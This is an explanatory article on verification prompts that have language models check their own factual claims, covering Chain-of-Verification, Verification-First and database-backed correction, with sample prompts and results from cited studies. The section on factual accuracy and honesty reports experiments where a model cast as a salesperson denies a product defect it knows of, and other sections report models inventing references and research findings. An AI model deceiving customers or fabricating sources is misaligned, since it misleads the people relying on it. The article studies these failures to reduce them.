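# Verification prompts: getting language models to check facts by instruction, without further training

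## What a verification prompt asks of a language model

A verification prompt tells a language model to check its claims in a fixed set of steps before it gives a final answer. Typically the model writes a draft, picks out the factual claims, turns each one into a question, answers the questions and corrects the draft. Anyone who can type into a chatbot can use such a prompt, because it doesn't require changing the model. People write verification prompts to reduce hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact.

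### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To answer a question, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model doesn't look up facts as it answers unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or a database.

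The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to answer. It usually includes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company running the service places ahead of whatever the user types. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its consumer Claude apps (Willison, 2026). The one in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) opens with the model's name and the ways people can reach it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives a developer's instructions precedence over a user's when they conflict. A user can type a verification prompt along with one question, or a developer can put it in the system prompt so that it applies to every conversation.

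Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. It requires example data, computing power and access to the model, and its effect persists in every later conversation. A prompt works only while it is in the text the model is processing. It cannot add facts to the weights, but it can change what the model writes before its answer, which can change the answer because each token depends on all the text before it. This takes more computation per question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A verification prompt is an easy way for an ordinary user to get that extra computation.

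### Why a model states falsehoods fluently

Language models learn grammar and spelling almost perfectly because both follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern. If the training text mentions one only once or never, a model can still write a normal sentence about it and fill in any plausible date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The instruction did not stop the model from guessing 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, when the right date is in autumn.

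Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) estimate a minimum error rate for rare facts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in that text was true. It rarely gets the capitals of countries wrong, because they appear many times. Post-training removes many factual errors but not all, partly because common scoring rules reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

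The same paper compares producing statements with judging them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and sort the pile by the probability the model gives to each. Then, roughly,

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

The theorem does not guarantee that a model will catch the errors in its own draft. It shows that judging is easier than producing when the errors to be judged are random, but the errors in a draft are ones to which the model gave enough probability to write them down.

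### Why a narrow question can succeed where a long answer failed

Self-checking can work because a model that makes a false statement often has the correct fact stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it within its original passage, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction (where did the band Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without writing out their reasoning first. Missing one of the four questions is enough to fail this test, so the figure reflects unreliable recall more than a complete inability to recall. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered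 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not known without it.

Language models retrieve facts less reliably in long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put the same 3,000 questions to 16 small open models twice, once singly and once in bundles of five. Nearly all the models did better on single questions. Within a bundle, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth, and after three wrong answers in a row the next was right only 24% of the time, compared with a starting level of 45%. Some of that last effect may come from the topics, half of which were obscure enough for a small model to miss several facts in a row anyway. In roughly three cases out of four, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong, more often both wrong, and asking again more narrowly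 does not help with a fact that the model cannot produce either way.

The best-known illustration comes from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023). ChatGPT put Hillary Clinton first when asked to list politicians born in New York City, but answered Chicago when asked where she was born. With an older model, Llama 65B, only about 17% of the names in such lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the narrow questions about individual names correctly. These percentages measure different tasks, because the list question goes from a city to people and the narrow question goes from a person to a city. Biographies usually state the fact in the second direction, and Calderon's team found the reverse direction harder in general. The gain may therefore come as much from the direction of the question as from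 its being short.

Some of the benefit of checking may also come simply from the model writing more before it answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% with no reasoning. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because it brought up related facts, but when some of those facts were invented, the final answer was more likely to be false. A verification prompt makes a model write many intermediate facts, so it brings both the benefit of related facts and the risk of invented ones.

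### A sample prompt

The following prompt contains the usual steps.

A verification prompt can ask a language model to work through several steps in order and show the result of each before giving a final answer. The model first drafts an answer and lists every factual claim in it, with a separate line for each name, date and number. For each claim, it writes one question that tests the claim without including the claimed answer. It then answers each question afresh, without relying on the draft, and writes "not known" if it does not know. It compares these answers with the draft and corrects or removes every claim that they contradict. It then gives the final answer, writing "(unconfirmed)" after each claim that none of its answers supports.

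Suppose a user adds the question "Who designed the Forth Bridge, when did it open, and how many workers died building it?" In this invented example, the draft names Thomas Bouch as the designer, 1890 as the year and 73 as the number of deaths. Bouch is a typical near miss because he had designed an earlier bridge for the same crossing, which the railway companies abandoned after his Tay Bridge collapsed. Step 2 yields three claims, and step 3 turns them into "Who designed the Forth Bridge?", "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?" and "How many workers died during its construction?" In step 4 the model answers "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker", "1890" and "not known". Step 5 replaces Bouch with Fowler and Baker, giving the final answer: "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890. During its construction 73 workers died (unconfirmed)."

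If a claim doesn't have the label, the model's answers about it were consistent, but they all came from the same weights and no outside source has confirmed the claim. Step 4 also doesn't remove the draft from the text the model is processing, and Dhuliawala's team, whose Chain-of-Verification procedure the sample follows in outline, found that models tend to repeat errors that appear in that text.

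### Three results to keep apart

A verification prompt may have three effects, any of which can occur without the others. It may reduce the number of false claims in the answer. It may lead to executed checks, which the model actually carries out rather than just reports. It may also improve verifiability, which is how easily a reader can confirm or refute a claim from what the answer supplies.

The model might name Fowler and Baker straight away, add that it has checked every claim, and cite a history of the bridge that does not exist. The answer would be true, but the model would have checked nothing, and a reader who looked for the book would not find it. Invented references remain common. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, collected 2,736 references that ChatGPT gave in answer to questions about orthopaedic treatment. They classed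 7% as fabricated, a category that also included studies missing from the medical index PubMed, and found only 49% correct in every detail. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even systems with web search made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

Real links can also lead to pages that don't fully support the answer. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) examined 1,609 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of these, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. An AI model made by Oumi, the startup behind the study, judged the support. It saw only the passages the links pointed to, so some of the missing support may be elsewhere on the same pages. Google objected that the test questions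 contain errors and do not resemble real searches, but neither objection explains much of the gap of 52 percentage points.

A model can carry out a check and still miss its error. If it answers "Who designed the Forth Bridge?" with "Thomas Bouch" a second time, it has done the step and confirmed its own mistake. Kalai's group reported a persistent error of this kind in the 2025 paper. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials, although the correct answer is 1.

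An answer can be verifiable without being true, as in an example from a New York Times report that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google produced a summary stating that there was no record of his induction and linking to the hall's own website, which lists him. Anyone who followed the link could discover the error in a minute. Errors are harder to catch when the reader has no reason to check. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Claude summarized one of his papers as proving that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper exists but did not study memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper.

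### Factual accuracy and honesty

Factual accuracy is how well a model's statements match the world, while honesty is how well they match what the model itself takes to be true. If the model drafts "Thomas Bouch" and gives the same name however the question is phrased, its error is sincere rather than dishonest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) includes experiments in which a system prompt casts the model as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. If the model in that role tells a customer that the product doesn't have a certain defect, but correctly reports the defect when asked neutrally, its statement to the customer is dishonest.

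A model can also make a true statement dishonestly. For example, it might take the bridge to have opened in 1883 but write 1890, the correct year, because the user seems to want that date.

All this assumes that someone can find out what the model takes to be true. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes do this by examining the model's internal workings, but when they cannot, honesty has no working definition. A common substitute, used in the MASK benchmark for honesty, is to compare what a model says under pressure with what it says in response to neutral prompts. The steps in the sample prompt are meant to catch sincere errors, and they give a model no reason to stop following an instruction to mislead.

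### Precision, recall and abstention

One more distinction concerns the counting. Take ten questions with one correct answer each. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known. Precision is the share of the answers given that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers available that the model gives. Invented results for one model might look like this:

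| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a verification prompt | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| With a verification prompt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Abstaining every time | 0 | 0 | 10 | undefined | 0 of 10 (0%) |

With the prompt, the model gives three fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a false answer would harm the person asking. It is a loss for a quiz but almost certainly a gain when the question is about the dose of a medicine. Reporting precision alone would hide the lost answer, and a model could reach very high precision by answering only the easiest of the ten questions.

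Two real models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, differ in this way on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answers a slightly larger share of all questions correctly (recall in the table above).

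## Writing the checking steps

The sample prompt follows Chain-of-Verification, a procedure that Dhuliawala and colleagues developed at Meta AI and ETH Zürich in 2023. The model drafts an answer, writes verification questions, answers those questions and revises the draft. Researchers still use the procedure as a baseline, and *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model on a similar sequence.

One worked example in the paper uses a question about the main cause of the Mexican–American War. The draft answer says that the war, dated 1846–1848, followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and that Mexico still considered Texas its territory despite the secession of 1835. The verification questions cover when the war started and ended, when the United States annexed Texas and when Texas seceded. The first two answers match the draft, but the third is 1836, and the final answer omits the whole clause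 about Mexico and Texas. This removes the doubtful date along with the true statement that Mexico still considered Texas its territory, which came closer to answering the question than anything in the final answer.

Llama 65B, the main model in the experiments, had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts contained worked examples of drafts, verification questions and corrected answers for it to imitate. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected that a more capable model could plan its checks from an instruction alone, but the Llama experiments did not test this. The Llama results are good evidence about the procedure but weaker evidence about a written instruction like the sample prompt.

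### What the model can see at each step

Dhuliawala's team tried four forms of the procedure, which differ mainly in what text is in the model's context when it answers a verification question.

| Form | In view while the model answers a question | Comparison with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and the earlier answers | While writing the final answer |
| Two-step | The questions and the earlier answers | While writing the final answer |
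| Factored | That one question | While writing the final answer |
| Factor+revise | That one question | In a separate prompt for each question, before the final answer |

In the joint form, a single prompt has the model write the questions and answers directly below the draft. If the draft contains an error, the model can copy it into the answer that was supposed to test it. The two-step form prevents this by moving the questions into a new prompt without the draft. The factored form also keeps the answers separate, so a mistake in one can't affect the next. Factor+revise then shows the model the draft again with one question and its answer, and asks whether they are consistent.

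A fixed prompt typed into a single conversation works much like the joint form, because everything the model has written stays in its context. Separate checking requires a new conversation or a small program that sends each prompt on its own.

It also costs more. For a passage with *s* sentences and *f* facts, the worst case for factor+revise is

number of prompts = 1 + *s* + 2*f*,

with one prompt for the draft, one per sentence to plan the questions, and two per fact to answer and compare. A biography with 10 sentences and 17 facts would need up to 45 prompts. A program can send many of them at the same time, so the wait is much shorter than the total suggests, but someone copying questions by hand would have to put several into each message.

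### Results on Llama 65B

The simplest test used 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers scored against Wikidata, a public database. Without checking, the average list contained 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones, a precision of 0.17. The two-step form raised precision to 0.36, with 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones per list. Over all 56 lists, that means about 127 fewer wrong names and 12 fewer correct ones. But the lists now averaged only about one name each, and nearly two in three names were still wrong.

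The joint form reached 0.29 and the factored form 0.32. The two-step and factored forms kept the same number of correct names, and their counts of wrong names differed by only about six over the whole test, so the result doesn't show which is better.

For a second test, the team took 418 questions with several short answers from a collection called MultiSpanQA. One asks who invented the first printing press and in what year. The score here is F1, which combines precision and recall:

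F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score rose from 0.39 without checking to 0.46 with the joint form and 0.48 with the factored form. With the factored form, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting doubtful claims cannot raise recall, so the procedure must have supplied some correct answers that were missing without it. There was no sign of this in the results for the list questions.

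In the third test, the model wrote biographies. An automatic scorer, FActScore, checked the facts in each one against retrieved text and reported the percentage it supported. Multiplying that percentage by the number of facts gives only a rough count of correct and wrong facts per biography, because both figures are averages over many biographies.

| Form | Score | Facts per biography | Correct | Wrong |
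|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the wrong facts and lost only about half a correct fact per biography. The joint and factored forms removed fewer wrong facts and lost three to four times as many correct ones. Most of the improvement over the joint form came from the explicit comparison, which added 7.7 points, while hiding the draft and separating the questions added 2.9. The paper did not test the explicit comparison with the draft in view throughout, although this would be the easiest improvement to add to a single-conversation prompt.

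The pattern repeated with two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The score rose from 45.3 to 68.6 while the number of facts fell from 15.6 to 9.0, a loss of about one correct fact and nearly six wrong ones. The counts matter because a method can score higher while leaving far fewer facts. SelfCheckGPT, a rival method, looks for statements that disagree with further samples from the model. At its strictest setting it scored 76.5, higher than any form of Chain-of-Verification, but it left only three facts per biography.

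The paper has no placebo prompt for Llama 65B, so it can't rule out that the checks helped only because the model wrote more text before its final answer. The closest test is a run in which Llama 2 70B Chat was given the added sentence "Let's think step by step". Its biography score barely changed (41.3 to 41.1) and its precision on the Wikidata lists fell from 0.12 to 0.08. This is some evidence that extra text alone was not enough, but it comes from a different model that was given no worked examples. All these models are also several generations old, and *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found little or no improvement from the procedure with newer models in chemistry.

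### Wording the questions

Llama did much better on individual questions about birthplaces than on the Wikidata lists, and the errors in such lists suggest a reason besides the direction of the question. ChatGPT wrongly listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York City, and it repeated both names when the researchers reworded the request. Clinton had represented New York in the Senate, and Bloomberg had been the city's mayor. A request for names probably brings up politicians with any strong connection to the city, whereas "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is only about her birthplace.

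A wrong answer to a question of this kind also tends to remove a name from the list, which does less harm than keeping a wrong one. Suppose the model gets 70% of birthplaces right, whoever the person is. It will then confirm about 70% of the correct names and lose the rest. A wrong name stays only if the model mistakenly answers with the city that the user asked about. The Wikidata counts fit this reasonably well, because the two-step lists had 64% as many correct names as the unchecked lists but only 23% as many wrong ones. With a yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York City?", any mistake about a wrong name would keep it on the list.

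Dhuliawala's team compared three wordings of the checking question on 55 harder list questions made from Wikipedia categories such as "Mexican animated horror films". Precision was 0.12 without any check. With the factored form, it was 0.22 when the model wrote open questions, 0.19 when it wrote yes/no questions, and 0.16 with a fixed template ("Does X answer the question?"). The template makes the model judge every condition at once, here whether the film is Mexican, animated and a horror film, while a question written for the particular claim can test one condition at a time.

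With the joint form, open and yes/no questions both gave 0.15. This makes sense because the claimed answer still appears in the draft a few lines above, even when the question leaves it out. The differences are small and come from 55 questions, but they suggest that open wording helps much less in the same conversation as the draft than in a separate one.

The same paper shows ChatGPT agreeing with false statements when the question invites a yes. Later models seem to lean the other way. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, once as a choice between two named options and once in yes/no form. On the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times, but gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times. The other four models shifted in the same direction. When the question became "Do you disagree that…?",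 "no" stood for the first option, and all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option when the options were named. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", but these counts look more like a shift towards the second option, whichever word stands for it. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern, and results on legal texts may not carry over to general facts. Still, if the format alone can change hundreds of answers, asking for a yes or no is a poor way to check a fact, whichever way the model leans.

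More questions are not necessarily better. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checking prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. Five prompts each asked for an immediate verdict on one aspect of the first answer: whether it was correct overall, whether visible evidence supported it, whether one could reason back from it to that evidence, whether it fitted the question and the scene, or whether it contained an error. The other three had the model write and answer one, two or three questions before giving a verdict. If the verdict was "no", the model tried again.

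| Accuracy (%) | Everyday images | School science | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 43.4 | 79.8 | 52.8 |
| Immediate verdict, weakest wording | 47.2 | 81.6 | 55.0 |
| Immediate verdict, strongest wording | 52.4 | 82.2 | 57.0 |
| One question of its own | 51.7 | 81.4 | 53.7 |
| Two questions | 50.6 | 80.9 | 52.1 |
| Three questions | 50.2 | 80.6 | 51.4 |

On everyday images, the wording of the prompt for an immediate verdict changed accuracy by five points, and no wording was best on all three sets. Every additional question lowered accuracy on every set. On tables, the prompts with two and three questions did worse than no check. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions carry over the uncertainty of the model that writes them, distract it from the original task and introduce new mistakes.

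The comparisons among the prompts are more trustworthy than the comparison with no check. A later table in the paper, which appears to describe trained versions of the model, repeats the figures for the five immediate-verdict prompts. The paper also reports the same accuracy, to two decimals, for the untrained model and a model trained by reinforcement learning without the checking objective. Some of the gain over no check may therefore come from training or from a mix-up between tables.

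These results can be reconciled with those of Chain-of-Verification because the tasks differ. A question about an image usually has one short answer, so there is no long draft to break into claims, and a second or third question only adds opportunities for error. The biographies each contained more than a dozen facts, and each question checked a different one. Zhu's team also ran Chain-of-Verification as a baseline and reported average gains of 2.4 to 3.0 points over no check on three small models, though the doubt about the no-check figures applies to these gains too. Together, the results suggest that a prompt should ask only one question per claim.

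### Checking a candidate before solving the problem

Chain-of-Verification hides the draft from the model during checking. Verification-First instead gives the model an answer before it has done any work, even one chosen at random. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) offer the model "1" as a guess for mathematics problems, warn that the guess may be wrong, and ask the model to check it against the question before solving the problem step by step.

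In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10 cents. If the model first has to test the guess that the ball costs $1, it works out that the bat would cost $2 and the two together $3, not $1.10. This test requires it to write down both conditions of the puzzle, which makes it more likely to reach the correct answer.

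Wu and Yao turn this into a formal argument. Each condition *c* in a problem allows a set of answers S(*c*), and the correct answer lies in the overlap of all these sets. A model that overlooks a condition is searching too large a set, which they call S_CoT after chain-of-thought, the usual name for step-by-step reasoning. If testing a wrong guess brings up an overlooked condition *c*, the set shrinks to

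S_VF = S_CoT ∩ S(*c*),

which still contains the correct answer and fewer wrong ones. The argument assumes that the model notices which condition the guess breaks and then respects that condition when it solves the problem. Neither is guaranteed. In a problem about renovating a house, a model correctly rejected "1" but then read "increased the value by 150%" as "increased the value to 150%" and got the profit wrong, although ordinary step-by-step reasoning had got it right. Wu and Yao report a fair number of such reversals, mainly in models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

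On average, the method helped every model tested. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 62% to 74% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Qwen2.5-14B improved from 91% to 96%. On MATH500, a harder set, the 14B model improved from 75.6% to 78.8%. The models wrote roughly 20–50% more text. Guesses of "1" and "2025" worked about equally well, which suggests that the benefit comes from the checking and not from any hint in the number.

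Gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that depend more on knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 49.5% to 50.5%, or two more correct answers, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 43.4% to 48.0%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 94.9% with the method, which cut its errors by about 30%, but this is only about four questions because the model already made few errors.

A random guess doesn't help with programming tasks, because checking a program that prints "Hello World" teaches the model nothing useful. For these tasks, the model first wrote a program, and a second prompt then showed it that program without the reasoning behind it. On the HumanEval programming set, Qwen2.5-14B solved 91.5% of the tasks at the first attempt and 96.9% after this check, compared with 95.1% when the second prompt also contained the earlier reasoning. Prompts without the reasoning scored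 higher in all eight such comparisons, by 0.1 to 8.2 points. The prompts also differed in wording, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

Whether to show the model an answer or hide it depends on whether the question contains enough information to refute a wrong one. The bat-and-ball puzzle does, because anyone can check a proposed price against its two conditions. Nothing in the question "Who designed the Forth Bridge?" conflicts with the wrong answer "Thomas Bouch", so showing the model that name tests nothing and makes the name easier to repeat. Wu and Yao tested Verification-First only on benchmarks for reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, so their results are not evidence that it reduces hallucinations about names and dates. Checking answers against the conditions in a question does carry over to some factual questions. When a user asks for politicians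 born in New York City, for example, a verification prompt can have the model check that each person named is a politician and was born there.

### A revised prompt

The revised version of the sample prompt uses three messages and two conversations. The first message goes in with the user's question:

1. Draft an answer.
2. List the factual claims in the draft, with one name, date or number on each line. If the question sets conditions that an item must meet, list each condition as a separate claim about each item.
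3. Write one question for each claim. Name the subject in full, ask for the fact itself, and leave out the version of it that the draft gives. Do not write yes/no questions. Then stop.

The user opens a new conversation and pastes in the questions alone, with this instruction:

4. Answer each question on its own. Write "not known" if you do not know the answer.

The answers go back into the first conversation with the last two steps:

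5. For each claim, put the draft's version beside the new answer and write "agree", "conflict" or "not known".
6. Write the final answer. Leave every claim marked "agree" as it is. Correct or remove each claim marked "conflict", and keep the rest of its sentence. Write "(unconfirmed)" after each claim marked "not known".

The biggest change is the new conversation, which turns something like the joint form into something like the two-step form. There is only weak evidence for the simpler approach of pasting the whole draft into a new conversation and asking for a review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviewing in a fresh conversation gave an F1 of 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original conversation (21.7%) but not significantly better than a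 single review there (27.1%). An earlier version of the paper also claimed an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that it came from the first of three runs and excluding another run whose records could not be trusted.

There is some reason to think that a model treats its own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, and measured

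blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average was 64.5%. A model might leave "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in its own answer but correct the same sum when the user wrote it. However, Tsui had planted most of these errors. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected when Tsui presented those errors as someone else's. Pasting a draft into a new conversation as if another person had written it would therefore catch only a few of the errors that matter.

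A fresh conversation doesn't remove a model's preference for its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it, even after allowing for judges that accept almost anything and errors that all the models tend to accept. The revised prompt therefore includes the questions but not the draft, so the model has no answer to accept. It can still repeat the error of naming Bouch as the designer of the Forth Bridge if its weights favour that answer.

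Because the questions are now sent without the draft, each has to make sense by itself. In the earlier example, the third question was "How many workers died during its construction?", which is unclear on its own. Step 3 changes it to "How many workers died during the construction of the Forth Bridge?" The ban on yes/no questions comes from the list experiments and from Braun's results. The sample prompt already had the limit of one question per claim, and the image experiments support keeping it.

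Step 2 now separates the conditions, which is the part borrowed from Verification-First. For a list of Mexican animated horror films, the model has to write separate questions about each film's country, technique and genre, whereas the template only had it check whether the film answered the question. This produces many questions, which seems worthwhile for a list of five films but probably not for fifty.

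Step 5 was added because the explicit comparison brought the largest gain in the biography test. Readers can also inspect its verdicts, although a column of "agree" doesn't prove that the model compared anything. For this reason, *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026) scores the headings a model writes separately from the check itself.

The last step limits what the model may change. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that a checker that just writes another fluent solution can overturn a correct answer, and recommends keeping the original unless the check finds a concrete inconsistency. The sample prompt already restricted corrections to contradicted claims, but it did not protect the text around them. Under the new wording, if the check found a conflict over the year Texas seceded, the draft would lose only the date and keep the statement about Mexico's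 claim to Texas.

This combination of steps is untested. A user who doesn't want to move text between two conversations can delete "Then stop" and paste all six steps into one message, which restores the joint form with step 5 added. In the original experiments, the joint form without step 5 achieved about 60% of the best gain in precision on the Wikidata lists, but only about a third of the best gain on the biographies.

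## When rechecking from memory corrects an answer and when it spoils one

Step 6 of the revised prompt tells the model to correct or remove every claim that conflicts with its second answer. If both answers come from the model's own weights, either could be wrong, so some changes will replace a true claim with a false one. The check lowers the error rate only if it fixes more errors than it introduces.

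### An equation for the error rate after a check

Polat, Kurban and colleagues put this into an equation in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. For a set of claims that the model states both before and after the check,

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d·r_p) + (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ

- e₀ is the starting error, the share of claims that are wrong before the check, and e₁ is the share that are wrong after it.
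- r_d is the share of wrong claims that the check detects.
- r_p is the share of detected errors that the model repairs.
- φ is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct claims that the check flags as wrong.
- ρ is the share of falsely flagged claims that the model then breaks by changing them to something false.

A wrong claim becomes right only if the check detects it and the model then repairs it, which happens to a share r_d·r_p of the wrong claims. The rest stay wrong and make up the first term. A correct claim becomes wrong only if the check flags it by mistake and the model then changes it to something false. These claims make up the second term, the harm. The equation follows from counting these cases and holds for any check that leaves unflagged claims unchanged.

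Two cases show how much the result depends on the rates. The first uses the rates that Polat's team measured when a program checked molecular formulas against a database (e₀ = 0.22, r_d = 0.82, r_p = 0.97), and leaves out the harm term. The second is a hypothetical self-check with the same starting error and r_d = 0.5, r_p = 0.2, φ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2.

| Per 1,000 claims | Database check | Weak self-check |
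|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 220 | 220 |
| Errors detected | 180 | 110 |
| Errors repaired | 175 | 22 |
| Correct claims falsely flagged | left out | 234 |
| Correct claims broken | left out | 47 |
| Wrong after the check | 45 (4.5%) | 245 (24.5%) |

The observed error rate after the database check was about 4%, close to the calculated rate. The rates used in the calculation come from the same experiment, so the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what the rates would be elsewhere. The weak self-check finds half of all errors but still raises the error rate, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones and it spoils some of them.

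Rearranging the equation gives the starting error above which a check helps:

e₀ > φ·ρ / (r_d·r_p + φ·ρ)

For the weak self-check, the threshold is 37.5%. If its rates stayed the same, it would lower a model's error rate from 50% to 48% but double the errors of a model that starts at 5%. A checking prompt that helped an early model can therefore harm a better one, unless the better model is also better at checking.

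Checking can only do harm when all the initial answers are correct. In one of the tests by Polat and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gave correct values for all 35 physical constants. After the database check, they had 34 and 33 right, respectively. The verifier had compared one constant with a value based on an outdated convention. These losses disappeared when the team corrected its reference values and reran the test.

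### A test in chemistry and materials science

In the main experiment, four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B) answered 528 prompts about molecules and crystals three times each. The answers included molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups (the symmetry types of crystals). Databases list all of these, so a program could grade the answers. The models made no formula errors on well-known compounds, but got 58% of formulas wrong in the group of most recently reported compounds.

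Two of the methods, self-critique and Chain-of-Verification, relied on the model alone. In self-critique, the model reviewed its answer and revised it. In database-backed correction, a program extracted each claim and compared it with a reference value. The program gave the model the reference value, and prompted it to answer again, only if the two disagreed.

| Wrong answers, as a share of those the program could grade | Molecular formula | Formation energy | Space group |
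|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.7% | 31.3% | 5.8% |
| Self-critique | within 1 point of no check | 38% | within 1 point of no check |
| Chain-of-Verification | 18.8% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Database-backed correction | 4% | 24% | no significant change |

On formation energies, the unchecked run had 116 wrong and 255 correct answers. Self-critique fixed 35 of the wrong answers (roughly 30%) and broke 55 of the correct ones (22%). At those rates, it would help only if more than about 42% of the model's initial answers were wrong. Database-backed correction fixed 45 and broke 18, so most of its advantage over self-critique came from breaking fewer correct answers.

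Some of that damage may be a grading error. Many formation energies are negative, and the grading program could not read the typographic minus sign, which appeared in about a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers. The 29.5% for Chain-of-Verification comes from a second grading that allowed for this. The team did not publish a corrected figure for self-critique, so some of the 55 "broken" answers may have been correct but written with a typographic minus sign. It is therefore safer to conclude that self-critique brought no improvement than that it did harm.

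Chain-of-Verification removed about 13% of the errors on formulas. Polat's team also counts it as no improvement, which is fair only for space groups and formation energies. The gain on formulas was small compared with the database's, and the procedure took four model calls per question, while database-backed correction averaged 1.75.

The weaker models gained most from the database. Formula errors fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 8% and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 0%, and neither change was statistically significant.

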